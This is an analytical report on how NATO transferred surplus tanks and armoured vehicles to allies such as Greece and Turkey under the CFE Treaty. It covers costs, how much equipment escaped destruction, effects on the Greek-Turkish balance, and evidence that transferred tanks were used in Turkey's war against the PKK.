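Dante Fascell, who introduced the bill, told the House that it would cost the country nothing extra, and William Broomfield, the Republican who spoke after him, agreed. The bill's text in the Congressional Record is weaker than they suggested. It allowed the United States to use inspection, repair and transport services from NATO or individual allies to eliminate the direct costs of the transfers. It also allowed the United States to accept allied services or money for destroying its own surplus. Nothing in it barred the government from spending its own money, and the government did spend some.

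### Why was the House told 30 percent?

The United States supplied two thirds of all the weapons and more than four fifths of the tanks, although Fascell had also told the House that the American portion was only 30 percent of the programme. He said other NATO countries would bear 70 percent of the costs and supply 70 percent of the equipment.

The plan had changed little since the executive branch's early version, which already had the United States giving 1,993 of the 2,600 tanks. Counting tanks, armoured combat vehicles and artillery together, the early plan had the United States giving 2,709 of the 3,844 weapons that allies were to receive, or 70 percent, and other donors giving the remaining 30 percent. The most likely explanation is that somebody reversed the percentages.

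Another possibility is that 30 percent was the American share of the costs that NATO paid jointly, and that Fascell or an aide wrongly applied it to the equipment as well. In that case, the $21 million American contribution reported by GAO would imply a total of about $70 million for the programme. The available sources don't show which explanation is right. Nobody in the House corrected the figure, and members approved the bill after hearing that the United States would be a minor donor, when it was going to be the main one.

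### Was it cheaper to give tanks away than to scrap them?

Destroying a tank under the treaty usually meant making specified cuts in the gun, its mounting and the hull. Wallner put the cost of Germany's whole reduction process at more than 100 million Deutschmarks. That is about 10,000 marks for each of the roughly 10,300 weapons Germany had to give up.

The Bundeswehr also had to pay to collect, store and guard weapons, because it had no specialised plants ready to dismantle them on a large scale when it took over the East German arsenal. By the end of 1993 it had spent 170 million marks on storing and guarding East German equipment and 733 million on destroying it, according to Nassauer. (These sums are larger than Wallner's, probably because they cover everything the East German army left behind, including its ammunition.) Nassauer concluded that it was cheaper and faster to send a weapon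 to a country that would pay for the transport, and perhaps for the weapon too, than to store and scrap it.

This reasoning applied mainly to East German equipment, while the tanks Germany gave away under the NATO plan were its own Leopards. But the treaty counted all tanks alike, so each Leopard sent to Turkey lowered Germany's liability by one and could mean one fewer East German T-55 to cut up.

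German arms manufacturers had mixed feelings about the gifts. Free tanks competed with the new ones they wanted to sell. But some surplus weapons needed upgrading in German factories before delivery, and Greece and Turkey were established customers of the German arms industry, especially its shipyards.

The financial argument for transferring weapons rather than destroying them is weak in the American case. The United States spent about $5.5 million on destroying 643 old weapons in Italy and Germany, according to GAO, or roughly $8,600 each. At that price, it could have scrapped its entire liability of 2,382 tanks, armoured combat vehicles and artillery pieces for about $20 million, close to the roughly $21 million that its share of NATO's transfer and destruction programme cost.

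The comparison is rough, because the $21 million also helped to pay for other countries' transfers and for some of the destruction, and newer tanks in other places might have cost more to scrap. Before the programme began, the Congressional Budget Office had estimated that destroying up to 1,000 American weapons would cost $5 million to $30 million, or at most about $30,000 each. If destruction had cost that much, the transfers would have been a bargain. At the prices the United States actually paid, giving the weapons away saved it little or nothing, but it did leave allies better equipped, as the law intended.

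### Who paid for transport and repair?

Most of the money came from NATO's common funds. The defence ministers had agreed in principle in December 1990 that existing funds could cover some costs of transferring and destroying weapons. The money went mainly on contracts to prepare, inspect, repair and ship the transferred weapons, and to destroy old ones.

Countries that neither gave nor received tanks therefore helped to pay. Malcolm Rifkind, the British defence secretary, stressed that Britain was not taking part in the programme, but Block pointed out that British contributions to NATO's infrastructure budget went towards transporting the equipment.

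It is less clear who paid to scrap the recipients' old weapons. SIPRI reported in 1991 that recipients would have to pay for this themselves. Two years later, GAO described a joint programme that funded some of the reductions its members had to make. The programme may have covered part of a cost that the original plan left to the recipients.

Shipping was expensive enough to matter to the poorer allies. Nassauer reports that Greece at one point had to delay deliveries of East German weapons under Germany's own aid programme because it could no longer afford the transport. Without common funding, the much larger NATO programme might have run into the same difficulty.

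### What the American auditors found

GAO estimated that the treaty would cost the United States $134.4 million from 1992 to 1994. Transfers and destruction accounted for about a fifth of this, $26.4 million, and nearly all of that was committed in the first year. Inspections and escorting foreign inspectors accounted for $33.2 million, and programme management for $38.2 million. GAO had to work out some of these figures itself because no official was responsible for adding up the treaty's costs.

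Their main complaint about the transfer and destruction programme concerned some 600 M-47 tanks in Italy. These were too old to be worth giving to anyone, and the Defense Department had already hired a contractor to destroy them. The treaty did not require their destruction, because the transfers alone were enough to take the United States from 5,904 tanks to 3,910, below its ceiling of 4,006. But in September 1992 the department agreed to pay about $1 million extra to have the M-47s destroyed two months sooner, in time for the treaty's first deadline in November 1993.

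The reason was a legal worry about cascading itself. On one obscure reading of the treaty, the United States had to destroy nearly 500 tanks by that deadline no matter how many it gave away, presumably the 475 that made up a quarter of its original liability. This contradicted the official US and NATO position that a proper transfer removed the liability altogether. No other party had ever put this reading forward, and a Defense Department official told the auditors that several countries would probably have been in breach if it were applied to everyone.

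Officials decided to satisfy it anyway, without considering the cost, so that nobody could question the American record. Contractors cut up the last of the M-47s at Buccino, in southern Italy, on 12 November 1993, a few days before the deadline.

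## What was destroyed in exchange, and how did NATO's strength change?

The six countries that received 2,450 tanks from their allies gave up about 3,100 of their own by November 1995. All except Portugal ended up with fewer but much better tanks than in 1990. But Greece and Turkey had room under the treaty for more armoured combat vehicles, so they mostly added those they received to what they already had. As a result, NATO had to destroy roughly 950 fewer weapons than it would have without the transfers.

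### The American M-47s

The United States scrapped 639 M-47 tanks and four M-44 howitzers. Italian contractors cut up 632 of the tanks at Buccino between 28 January and 12 November 1993. The other seven tanks and the howitzers were destroyed at a US Army depot at Germersheim in Germany, according to the Federation of American Scientists copy of the On-Site Inspection Agency's history. Photographs in the federation's *Reduction Process at Buccino, Italy* show a Czech team inspecting the severed pieces. Inspectors usually came twice, first to record serial numbers and later to match them to the scrap.

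The United States had a reduction liability of 1,898 tanks, but this was only a minimum, and it gave away or destroyed 2,633. The 1,994 tanks it gave away exceeded the liability by 96. It also destroyed 639 M-47s, which were too old to be worth giving away.

After the transfers and the scrapping, the United States should still have had 3,271 of the 5,904 tanks it declared in 1990. In November 1995 it had only 1,254 in the treaty's area of application. The other 2,000 or so must have been sent back to the United States or to the Gulf War. The treaty allowed a state that had met its liability to withdraw as many of its remaining tanks as it liked.

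In early 1996, The Independent's *A Farewell to 50,000 Arms* described American M60s at Germersheim that "have to be destroyed". It is unclear why, since the United States had finished its treaty reductions more than two years earlier. If the description is accurate, the army was scrapping the same kind of tank that it had recently been giving to allies.

### What the recipients gave up

The official history gives each country's holdings but not what it scrapped. Adding the tanks a country received to those it held in 1990, then subtracting those it held in November 1995, gives a rough estimate of the number scrapped. The 1995 figures below are from the Federation of American Scientists' *Residual Levels*, which also gives each country's net change since July 1992, so the 1992 figures can be calculated.

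| Tanks | Nov 1990 | July 1992 | Nov 1995 | Ceiling | Received | Given up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turkey | 2,823 | 3,008 | 2,608 | 2,795 | 1,017 | 1,232 |
| Greece | 1,879 | 1,971 | 1,735 | 1,735 | 840 | 984 |
| Spain | 854 | 858 | 630 | 794 | 311 | 535 |
| Denmark | 419 | 499 | 343 | 353 | 110 | 186 |
| Norway | 205 | 205 | 170 | 170 | 92 | 127 |
| Portugal | 146 | 146 | 174 | 300 | 80 | 52 |
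| **Total** | **6,326** | **6,687** | **5,660** | **6,147** | **2,450** | **3,116** |

The last column is an estimate. If a country also acquired tanks from elsewhere, it gave up more than the table shows. Some tanks may have left without being scrapped, for example if Turkey moved them to its exempt south-east. But the recipients had to reduce about 2,700 tanks by the treaty's methods to reach their ceilings, so those methods must account for most of the 3,116.

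Greece and Norway finished exactly at their ceilings. They gave up one old tank for each tank they received, plus the few they had been over the limit. Turkey went 187 below its ceiling. Spain went 164 below and gave up 224 more tanks than it received, so it shrank its tank force as well as modernising it. Only Portugal used room under its ceiling to add tanks. It could have added 154 and received 80, but its total rose by 28.

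Turkey, Greece and Denmark all had more tanks in July 1992 than in 1990, presumably because they received the new ones before scrapping the old ones. The ceilings did not become binding until November 1995, so recipients could legally keep both until then.

Turkey and Greece almost certainly scrapped M-47s and older M-48s. Spain and Portugal also had both types to dispose of, Norway had M-48s, and Denmark had British Centurions, a design from the 1940s. The Independent wrote that all the parties tried to destroy obsolete equipment and keep the newest, and called this a weakness of the treaty, though perhaps an inevitable one.

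### Where the headroom went

The same comparison for armoured combat vehicles gives a very different result.

| Armoured combat vehicles | Nov 1990 | July 1992 | Nov 1995 | Ceiling | Received |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turkey | 1,502 | 2,059 | 2,450 | 3,120 | 534 |
| Greece | 1,641 | 1,432 | 2,324 | 2,534 | 350 |
| Spain | 1,256 | 1,223 | 1,199 | 1,588 | 100 |
| Portugal | 244 | 280 | 367 | 430 | 154 |
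| Norway | 146 | 124 | 203 | 225 | 136 |
| Denmark | 316 | 316 | 303 | 316 | 0 |

Turkey's fleet grew by 948 vehicles (63 percent) and Greece's by 683 (42 percent), both more than the NATO plan supplied. Much of the difference probably came from Germany's separate aid programme, which sent 501 vehicles to Greece and 300 to Turkey. Greek holdings rose by 892 after July 1992, close to the 851 vehicles that the plan and the aid programme together provided. This suggests that the two sets of deliveries were separate and that nearly all of the growth came from second-hand vehicles.

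In Turkey the two programmes account for 834 of the 948 extra vehicles. Turkey presumably bought or built the rest.

Portugal's and Norway's holdings also grew, by 123 and 57 vehicles. Spain could have added 332 vehicles and received 100, but ended up with fewer than before.

None of the six recipients had more artillery in 1995 than in 1990. Turkey received 203 pieces, more than twice as many as it had headroom for in 1990, but still had 317 fewer in 1995 than in 1990.

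### How many weapons escaped destruction?

A transfer saved a weapon from destruction only if the donor would otherwise have had to destroy one and the recipient had room for it under its own ceiling. The table below applies both conditions to the holdings and ceilings of November 1990.

| | Fewer for donors to destroy | More for recipients to destroy | Net reduction in destruction |
|---|---|---|---|
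| Tanks | 2,354 | 2,370 | −16 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 1,013 | 57 | 956 |
| Artillery | 411 | 401 | 10 |
| **Total** | **3,778** | **2,828** | **950** |

The transfers slightly increased the number of tanks that NATO had to destroy. Portugal had room under its treaty limit for all 80 tanks it received, so 80 fewer tanks had to be destroyed. But the United States gave away 96 more tanks than it needed to, and for each of those, a recipient had to scrap a tank even though the United States would not have had to scrap one.

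Almost all of the weapons that were saved from destruction were armoured combat vehicles. The donors gave away 1,274, of which 261 were American vehicles that the United States could have kept under its own ceiling. The other 1,013 would otherwise have been scrapped. Norway was the only recipient without room under its treaty limits for everything it got, so it had to reduce 57 vehicles.

This estimate assumes that no country would have changed its ceilings and that donors and recipients would have destroyed only what the treaty required. The assumption about recipients is doubtful for Spain and Portugal, which gave up some vehicles voluntarily. Only 1,064 of the 1,274 transferred vehicles made a recipient's fleet larger. If all 261 unnecessary American gifts were among them, the estimate falls to about 800.

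The estimate could also be too low, because it leaves out the 801 vehicles that Germany sent to Greece and Turkey under its aid programme. These also used headroom under the recipients' treaty limits, and Germany would otherwise have had to dispose of them differently. Including them raises the total to about 1,750. A reasonable range is therefore 800 to 1,750 weapons, and 950 is the best figure for the NATO plan alone.

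According to Wallner, the parties had reduced a total of 47,424 weapons by November 1995, 95 percent of what the treaty required. These included 18,295 tanks, 17,435 armoured combat vehicles and 9,349 artillery pieces. Lachowski, in *Conventional arms control and security cooperation in Europe*, put the total at nearly 50,000. The parties announced a figure of more than 58,000 in May 1996, but that includes reductions after the deadline. The 950 weapons that escaped equal about 2 percent of Wallner's total, and even the high estimate is less than 4 percent.

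They matter more as a share of NATO's own reductions. A British minister told Parliament in June 1994 that the former Warsaw Pact countries had twice NATO's total liability (Hansard, 1994). That would put NATO's liability at roughly 16,600 weapons, and 950 is about 6 percent of that.

The Soviet Union avoided far more destruction by moving equipment before it signed. The Los Angeles Times (1990) reported that Soviet tanks in Europe had fallen from 41,580 at the start of negotiations to about 24,900, so about 16,680 would escape the treaty's destruction rules. The Soviet Union did not keep all of these tanks. Moscow said it had destroyed or converted as many as half of the 10,000 tanks it had earlier promised to cut unilaterally.

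### Old and new tanks compared

Because the treaty counted tanks without regard to quality, Greece could replace an M-47 with an M60A3 and report no change in its tank count. The M60A3's technology was about 25 years newer, and most of the difference was in how well the crew could see and aim.

| | M-47 | M-48, before upgrades | M60A3 | Leopard 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main gun | 90 mm | 90 mm | 105 mm | 105 mm |
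| Measuring range | Optical | Optical | Laser, with electronic computer | Optical at first; laser and computer on the late 1A5 version |
| Seeing at night | Little or no equipment | Searchlight on some | Thermal sight on most | Infrared at first; thermal sight on the 1A5 |
| Steel on front of hull | About 100 mm | About 110 mm | About 110 mm, more steeply sloped | About 70 mm |

Britain developed the 105-millimetre gun in the 1950s to defeat a new generation of Soviet tanks, and the M60 carried an American version of it. Accuracy probably mattered as much as power. An M-47 gunner had to judge distance through an optical rangefinder, which took time and was less precise at long range. In an M60A3, a laser measured the distance almost instantly and a computer calculated how to aim the gun.

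Thermal sights made an even larger difference at night. They detect heat, so a crew can find a target in complete darkness and often through smoke. An infrared searchlight also lets a crew see in the dark, but anyone else with an infrared viewer can see its source.

The gain depended on which model replaced which, and was largest where an M60A3 replaced an M-47. Some of the American tanks transferred were M60A1s, an earlier version without the laser or the thermal sight. These were only a modest improvement on the many M-48s that Greece and Turkey had already fitted with 105-millimetre guns and diesel engines. The Leopard 1 had thinner armour than the M-47 or the M-48, because its designers had chosen speed over protection.

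A recipient's tank force could shrink and still become stronger if the new tanks were sufficiently better than the old ones. Turkey gave up 1,232 tanks and received 1,017, so its force became stronger if each new tank was worth more than 1.2 old ones. The threshold for Greece is also about 1.2. It is 1.4 for Norway and 1.7 for Spain and Denmark, which cut their numbers more sharply. An M60A3 was surely worth more than 1.2 M-47s, so Greece and Turkey almost certainly gained. Whether Spain and Denmark gained depends more on which tanks they gave up.

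By 1995, transferred tanks could have made up about two fifths of Turkey's total and nearly half of Greece's.

### NATO's total strength

NATO as a whole had far fewer weapons at the end of the reduction period. Its members had 24,366 tanks in November 1990, including East German ones, according to the executive branch table printed with Woolsey's statement. Five years later they had 14,156, or 42 percent fewer. Across all five weapon categories, NATO's holdings fell by 27,372 between July 1992 and November 1995, to 57,194. Germany made half of those cuts and the United States another 30 percent. Only Greece, Turkey and Portugal increased their totals.

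The treaty did not cause all of these changes. The On-Site Inspection Agency's history, on the Federation of American Scientists website, warns against drawing conclusions from the numbers alone. The United States cut its weapons in Europe by 63 percent, largely because it had sent forces to the Gulf and was shrinking its army after the Cold War. By January 1999 the United States, the largest donor, had 846 tanks in the treaty area and was entitled to 4,006, according to the Arms Control Association, so the ceiling no longer constrained it much.

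The Congressional Budget Office tried to measure the quality of weapons as well as their numbers. Its 1991 memo, printed with Woolsey's statement, scored each model of weapon relative to others of its type, then weighted the scores and added them up for each side's ground forces. The memo compared the two sides as they would stand after full mobilisation, when reinforcements had arrived but fighting had not begun.

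| | Stronger side in central Europe | Ratio of ground forces |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | Warsaw Pact over NATO | 1.5 to 1 |
| After Soviet and east European cuts and German reunification | Warsaw Pact over NATO | 1.2 to 1 |
| After the Warsaw Pact's collapse | Neither (Soviet Union and NATO) | 1 to 1 |
| After the treaty | NATO over Soviet Union | 1.7 to 1 |
| After the treaty, with only 100,000 US troops in Europe | NATO over Soviet Union | 1.3 to 1 |

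The last row is closest to what happened on NATO's side, since the United States had 107,166 troops in Europe by November 1995. But the memo assumed that the Soviet Union would survive and keep up to 13,150 tanks west of the Urals, while Russia had 5,492 there in 1995. NATO's advantage was probably much larger than the memo predicted, even though NATO had cut its forces heavily.

The memo assumed that the United States would transfer weapons and allies would scrap older ones, but its scores do not measure what the recipients gained. It defined central Europe as Germany, Belgium, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Poland and Czechoslovakia, which excludes all six recipients. Moving a modern tank from Germany to Turkey would, if anything, have lowered NATO's score.

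The six recipient countries' share of NATO's tanks rose from 26 percent in 1990 to 40 percent in 1995. Greece and Turkey's combined share rose from 19 percent to 31 percent, mostly because the other allies made much larger cuts. Turkey also kept 527,670 military personnel, almost five times as many as the United States had in Europe.

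## What did the transfers do in Greece and Turkey?

The transfers gave Greece and Turkey better tanks and more armoured combat vehicles, and left the balance of tanks between them almost unchanged from 1990. Turkey received this equipment during a war with Kurdish insurgents, which it fought mostly in territory the treaty did not cover. Human Rights Watch showed that Turkish forces there used the same models that allies had supplied, but it did not trace any individual vehicle to the transfers. At least some of the M60 tanks used in that war probably came from them.

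### Two allies armed against each other

Greece and Turkey were both in NATO, but each planned for war with the other. They nearly went to war in 1974, when Turkey invaded Cyprus after a coup there backed by Greece's military government. They still disagreed about territorial waters, airspace and the seabed in the Aegean, and about whether Greece could station forces on islands near the Turkish coast. According to the Greek think tank ELIAMEP (2013), Greek planners worried about what they saw as Turkey's revisionist aims. Greece responded partly by keeping strong armed forces and partly by joining practically every arms control agreement open to it. The CFE Treaty was therefore partly a way for Greece to limit Turkey's forces.

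The war in Yugoslavia made the timing worse. Block reported in 1993 that analysts feared the fighting might spread to Macedonia or Kosovo and draw in Greece and Turkey on opposite sides. Western governments had also promised after the Gulf War not to send arms to areas of tension. Rifkind, the British defence secretary, told BASIC that events in Yugoslavia were no reason to change the programme.

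Baroness Chalker told Parliament in March 1994 that NATO itself had no military aid programme for Greece and Turkey, and that individual allies had offered them equipment (Hansard (1994)). This was formally correct, although NATO's ministers had endorsed the transfer plan and its common funds had paid for much of the shipping. Because the offers came from individual allies, each donor decided for itself what to send to which rival.

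### What American law meant by balance

Congress did try to look at the programme as a whole. The House bill printed in the Congressional Record required the president to consider American transfers together with those of other allies. Their combined "valuations" had to be consistent with the American policy of maintaining the military balance in the eastern Mediterranean. It was therefore not enough for the United States to treat Greece and Turkey evenly if Germany or the Netherlands favoured one of them.

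The policy came from section 620C of the Foreign Assistance Act, which Congress added in 1978 when it ended the arms embargo on Turkey. Under the section, American security assistance should preserve the existing balance of strength in the region, including between Greece and Turkey, but no ratio is given. For about a decade, though, Congress had usually given Greece seven dollars in military aid for every ten it gave Turkey.

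The American transfers came very close to this ratio. Greece received 671 American tanks and Turkey 932, or 7.2 for every ten. Adding armoured combat vehicles and artillery brings the totals to 905 and 1,254 weapons, which is again 7.2 for every ten. Officials appear to have applied the usual ratio, though the match may be a coincidence. Counting the other donors' transfers as well, as the bill required, Greece received 8.2 weapons for every ten that went to Turkey.

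But the bill referred to value, and some tanks were worth more than others. Published inventories from the later 1990s list 658 M60A3s and 274 of the older M60A1s in the Turkish army, and 312 M60A3s and 357 M60A1s in the Greek army. Turkey therefore received a larger share of the better version. The 169 Dutch Leopards that went to Greece partly made up for this.

The requirement also did not limit how much the two countries received in total. The president could satisfy it by arming neither country or by arming both, as long as neither gained much on the other. Once the United States had decided to give Turkey hundreds of tanks, the requirement was a reason to give Greece hundreds too.

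### Did the balance hold?

The table shows how many weapons Turkey had for each one in Greece, using the holdings both countries declared under the treaty.

| Turkish weapons per Greek weapon | November 1990 | November 1995 | If both filled their ceilings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.61 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 0.92 | 1.05 | 1.23 |

The ratio of tanks did not change, because both countries cut their totals by about 8 percent.

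In armoured combat vehicles, by contrast, Greece had 139 more than Turkey in 1990, but Turkey had 126 more than Greece in 1995. Turkey had more unused room under its ceiling, so it benefited more from the free vehicles.

These figures leave out any tanks Turkey kept in its exempt territory. If BASIC's higher count of Turkey's original tanks is right, Turkey had about twice as many tanks as Greece. Greece had no way to check this under the treaty, because inspectors could not visit the exempt part of Turkey.

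### Was it an arms race?

BASIC thought the programme was contributing to one. According to its figures, as Block reported them, Greece had 48.7 percent more tanks than it had started with and Turkey nearly 27 percent more. But these percentages are the tanks received as a share of the original stock, so they would be real increases only if neither country scrapped anything. British and American defence experts told Block that Greece and Turkey were apparently not scrapping their old tanks. The experts may have been right in July 1993, before the ceilings became binding, but by the 1995 deadline both countries had got rid of enough old tanks to comply.

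The better argument against the transfers was about the quality of the tanks. "We have vastly increased the ability of Greece and Turkey to fight each other," Natalie Goldring, a BASIC analyst, said in 1996, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Shares Weaponry With World, Report Says*. Goldring also said that the United States had transferred some tanks merely to avoid the higher cost of moving or destroying them. Marcy Agmon, a political scientist at the research organisation RAND, considered surplus equipment one of the less threatening issues in American military assistance and worried more about buyers pressing for advanced "smart" weapons.

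Agmon's point applies well to Greece and Turkey. Their most dangerous disputes were at sea and in the air, where tanks were of little use. The two armies could meet in Cyprus or on their short land border in Thrace, but a clash over an Aegean island would depend first on ships and aircraft. Both countries were modernising their ships and aircraft too, and cascading was one part of a much larger flow of arms. Turkey's programme to build 240 F-16 fighters with the United States was worth about $7.6 billion. GAO's *Greece and Turkey* (1995) put American defence-related assistance to the two countries at about $2.6 billion for fiscal years 1992 to 1994.

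The Greek analyst Tsakonas wrote in *Greek-Turkish Relations Towards the 21st Century* that the end of the Cold War had not eased relations between the two allies, and that both still spent far more on defence than other NATO members. Many years later, the Turkish think tank SETA (2024), writing about Turkey's suspension of the CFE Treaty, argued that Turkey's arms programme was transparent and predictable and that Greece had no reason to fear it.

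The same donors supplied tanks to both Greece and Turkey, and the treaty capped the totals, so "arms race" describes the tank transfers poorly. In an arms race, each side builds up in response to the other. The term fits armoured combat vehicles better, since both fleets grew. But allies donated most of the extra vehicles, and it is hard to say how many either country would have bought in response to the other.

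### The part of Turkey outside the treaty

The treaty's area of application ended at a line across Turkey from the Iranian border to the Mediterranean near Mersin. South and east of the line, Turkey borders Iran, Iraq and Syria, none of which had accepted any limits, so Turkey wanted no limits on its own forces there. Greece objected to the western end of the line because it wanted the treaty to cover the port of Mersin, from which Turkey had launched its invasion of Cyprus. The negotiators never settled this. They wrote that the line runs to Gözne, a village in the hills above Mersin, "and thence to the sea", without specifying where it would reach the coast.

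The exempt territory also contained most of the area where Turkey was fighting the Kurdistan Workers Party (PKK), an armed group that had been at war with the state since 1984. Weapons there did not count towards Turkey's ceilings. A tank that Turkey received in the west and later moved into this territory would stop counting too, although Turkey would already have had to scrap an old tank to make room for it.

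Article III of the treaty contained a second gap. Armoured personnel carriers and infantry fighting vehicles did not count, even inside the treaty's area, if they belonged to an organisation designed for internal security in peacetime. In Turkey the obvious example was the Jandarma, a rural police force under the interior ministry whose conscripts trained as soldiers. Turkey could have stopped counting armoured carriers by transferring them to the Jandarma. The exemption did not cover tanks or artillery, and the Jandarma had no tanks.

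Turkey's declared holdings give a rough upper limit on how many tanks it could have moved out of the treaty area. Turkey had to scrap enough old tanks to get down to its ceiling, and in November 1995 it declared 187 fewer than the ceiling allowed. So unless it had also acquired tanks from elsewhere, it can have moved a net total of no more than about 187 into the exempt territory in the south-east and kept them there. It could still have sent M60s there in exchange for the same number of older tanks, or deployed tanks there temporarily before the count.

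Turkish units worked on both sides of the boundary of the exempt territory. Two of Turkey's four armies had counter-insurgency duties, one with its headquarters at Malatya, inside the territory, and the other at Erzincan, just outside it.

### What Human Rights Watch found

*Weapons Transfers and Violations of the Laws of War in Turkey* (Human Rights Watch, 1995) provides the most detailed evidence about the weapons Turkey used in the south-east. In 28 days of field research, the organisation documented 29 incidents that took place between March 1992 and April 1995. Its investigators interviewed more than 100 people, over 50 of whom had witnessed relevant events. They held the interviews outside the war zone, in western Turkey and northern Iraq, and withheld witnesses' names for their safety.

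Former Turkish soldiers identified the weapons in two of the cases. In others, investigators showed witnesses pictures of small arms and vehicles. When a witness could not name a model, the investigators often inferred its origin from what Turkey owned. This method works well for helicopters, because almost all of Turkey's helicopters were American. It is less reliable for armoured vehicles, which Turkey had acquired from several countries over several decades.

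Human Rights Watch concluded that Turkish forces had burned villages, expelled their inhabitants, fired indiscriminately at civilians, tortured people and carried out summary executions. It also documented serious abuses by the PKK, including executions and attacks on the families of pro-government militiamen. Turkey's interior minister said about 19,000 people had died in the war by June 1995.

The Turkish campaign relied most heavily on helicopters. Armoured carriers and armoured cars were involved in the abuses more often than tanks. The army did not use tanks widely in this kind of war, and used them mainly to shell towns and villages.

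The clearest case is the attack on the town of Şırnak on 18–20 August 1992. A conscript stationed at the local base said that M48 and M60 tanks and 105-millimetre artillery fired into the town, and that M60s later drove in and stayed for a day. Troops entered in M113 armoured carriers. The attack killed 22 civilians and wounded more than 60, and most of the town's 25,000 people fled. The government said it was responding to a PKK assault by 1,000 to 1,500 fighters, a figure the interior minister later cut by about half. The conscript described only light and sporadic fire from the town, and the army presented no captured or dead guerrillas.

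In October 1993, witnesses saw tanks shell the village of Zengök, in Muş province. Human Rights Watch thought the tanks were probably M48s or M60s but could not confirm the model. The Human Rights Foundation of Turkey reported that in January 1994 a tank battalion near Cizre fired at random after hearing gunfire, and that one of its shells killed three people, including an infant.

### Did these weapons come from cascading?

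Human Rights Watch called the treaty a "tremendous boon" to Turkey's security forces, including those fighting in the south-east. The organisation believed that Turkey had used the types of weapon transferred under the treaty, "or similar systems", in that region. It did not match serial numbers or delivery records to any of the 29 incidents, so it linked the models used to the models transferred but did not show that any particular transferred vehicle was involved.

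How much the model reveals depends on whether Turkey had other vehicles of the same kind.

| Weapon | Cascaded to Turkey | Did Turkey have others? | Can the model show where one came from? |
|---|---|---|---|
| M60 tank | 932 | Probably not | Yes, probably |
| Leopard 1 tank | 85 | Yes | No |
| M113 armoured carrier | Most of the 534 armoured combat vehicles | Yes, many | No |

The evidence is strongest for the M60. Human Rights Watch reports that Turkey received 1,509 M60s in 1992 and 1993, through cascading and a separate programme for surplus American equipment. But it warns that this figure may be inaccurate, because Turkey and the United States had reported contradictory numbers to the United Nations. Turkish inventories from the later 1990s list 932 M60s, exactly the number the United States cascaded. Most likely, the higher figure counts some tanks twice and all of Turkey's M60s came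 from cascading.

If so, the M60s at Şırnak were cascaded tanks, and must have been among the first to arrive. That is possible, since Turkey's declared holdings had already risen by 185 tanks by July 1992. However, the conscript came from a transport unit and could have mistaken M48s for M60s, which were developed from the M48 and look much like it. Turkey therefore probably used cascaded tanks against Şırnak. How many it sent to the south-east in total is unknown.

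The Leopards show why dates matter. The German aid organisation Medico International reported in 1992 that Turkish forces had used Leopard tanks while emptying Kurdish villages. Those cannot have been the 85 cascaded Leopards, which Turkey reported receiving in 1993. (Human Rights Watch's account of the report says that the tanks came from East Germany, which must be a mistake, because the Leopard was a West German tank.)

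There is no good way to tell for the M113s, because the M113 was the Turkish army's standard armoured carrier and one it already had could be practically identical to a cascaded one. There is also no clear evidence that Turkey gave cascaded M113s to the Jandarma. Human Rights Watch lists mainly Soviet-designed BTRs and various German, British and American types for that force.

### Germany's suspensions and the governments' replies

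Germany stopped arms deliveries to Turkey three times:

- In 1992, it imposed an embargo in response to Turkish attacks on Kurds and lifted it three months later.
- In April 1994, it halted deliveries to investigate allegations that Turkey had used German-supplied BTR-60 armoured carriers in the south-east.
- In March 1995, it froze them after Turkish troops invaded northern Iraq in pursuit of the PKK. It ended the freeze that September, releasing $110 million in aid for two frigates.

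Only the first dispute came early enough to affect cascading, which was over by the end of 1993. The second concerned BTR-60s from Germany's own aid programme. Germany had supplied them, like its other East German equipment, on condition that Turkey would not use them against the Kurds. When journalists and human rights groups produced pictures of BTRs in the south-east, Turkey replied that the vehicles had come from Russia. Germany eventually accepted this explanation and resumed deliveries.

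Turkey's answer may have been true, since it had reported receiving 115 BTR-60s and BTR-80s from Russia. But a false answer would have been hard to disprove, because a photograph of a BTR-60 does not normally show who supplied it. Germany had set a condition without securing any independent way to check whether Turkey was keeping it.

The United States did not make its arms transfers depend on Turkey's human rights record. In June 1995 the State Department told Congress that Turkish forces had used American equipment in operations where abuses occurred, and that it was "highly likely" they had used it while emptying villages. The department said it had no reliable information on what equipment was used in extrajudicial killings. One American official told Human Rights Watch that Turkey would not say which weapons it had used in specific incidents, and that "we can't spy on them". That same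 month General John Shalikashvili, the most senior American officer, urged Congress not to cut military aid to Turkey and said its military leaders were backing progress on human rights.

Human Rights Watch sent the Turkish government 22 questions in August 1995. Turkey's embassy in Washington replied, arguing that the PKK was a terrorist organisation, that most of its victims were innocent Kurds, and that the fighting did not amount to an internal armed conflict, but by the end of October the government had not answered the questions.

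In March 1996, Lord Kennet asked the British government whether American arms for Greece and Turkey had stayed within the treaty's limits (Hansard (1996)). Baroness Chalker replied by citing the treaty's limits, information exchanges and inspections "within the area of application", which excluded south-eastern Turkey.

### Where the tanks went later

In spring 2026 the Greek newspaper To Vima reported that Greece was close to an agreement to give Cyprus a significant number of Leopard 1A5 tanks. They would replace 82 Russian-made T-80s, for which Cyprus was struggling to find spare parts. These Leopards probably did not come from the cascading that helped Greece to modernise. The Leopards that Greece received that way were all Dutch, and the Dutch army had its own upgraded version. The 1A5 was a German upgrade, and Germany cascaded no tanks to Greece. Greece acquired Leopard 1A5s from Germany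 through separate deals.

Greece could not easily have offered its American M60s, because a US law restricts the movement of American-supplied arms to Cyprus. The State Department held that Turkey could lawfully move such weapons there if Turkish forces kept exclusive control of them. But Basdekis (2005), in *Transfer of Weapons to Cyprus; 22 U.S.C. § 2373*, a memo for the advocacy group American Hellenic Institute, argued that the law prohibits both Turkey and Greece from moving them there under any circumstances.

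In the 2000s an Israeli company rebuilt 170 of Turkey's older M60A1 tanks with a 120-millimetre gun and new armour. Turkey sent some of these rebuilt tanks into northern Syria in 2016, more than 20 years after the United States gave them away to meet its treaty limits in Europe.

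## Did cascading evade the purpose of the treaty?

Cascading was legal, and it did little harm to the treaty's two main aims, which were to balance forces at lower levels and to end the threat of surprise attack. The charge of evasion is stronger for armoured combat vehicles than for tanks, because recipients below their limits could keep their old vehicles as well as the transferred ones. It is stronger still against the Soviet Union, which moved some 57,000 weapons beyond the Urals before it signed.

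### The case against the transfers

NATO's donors met much of their obligation by transferring weapons to allies, so roughly 950 weapons survived that would otherwise have had to be destroyed. When recipients scrapped tanks, they chose the worst in the alliance, so NATO's numbers fell by more than its fighting power.

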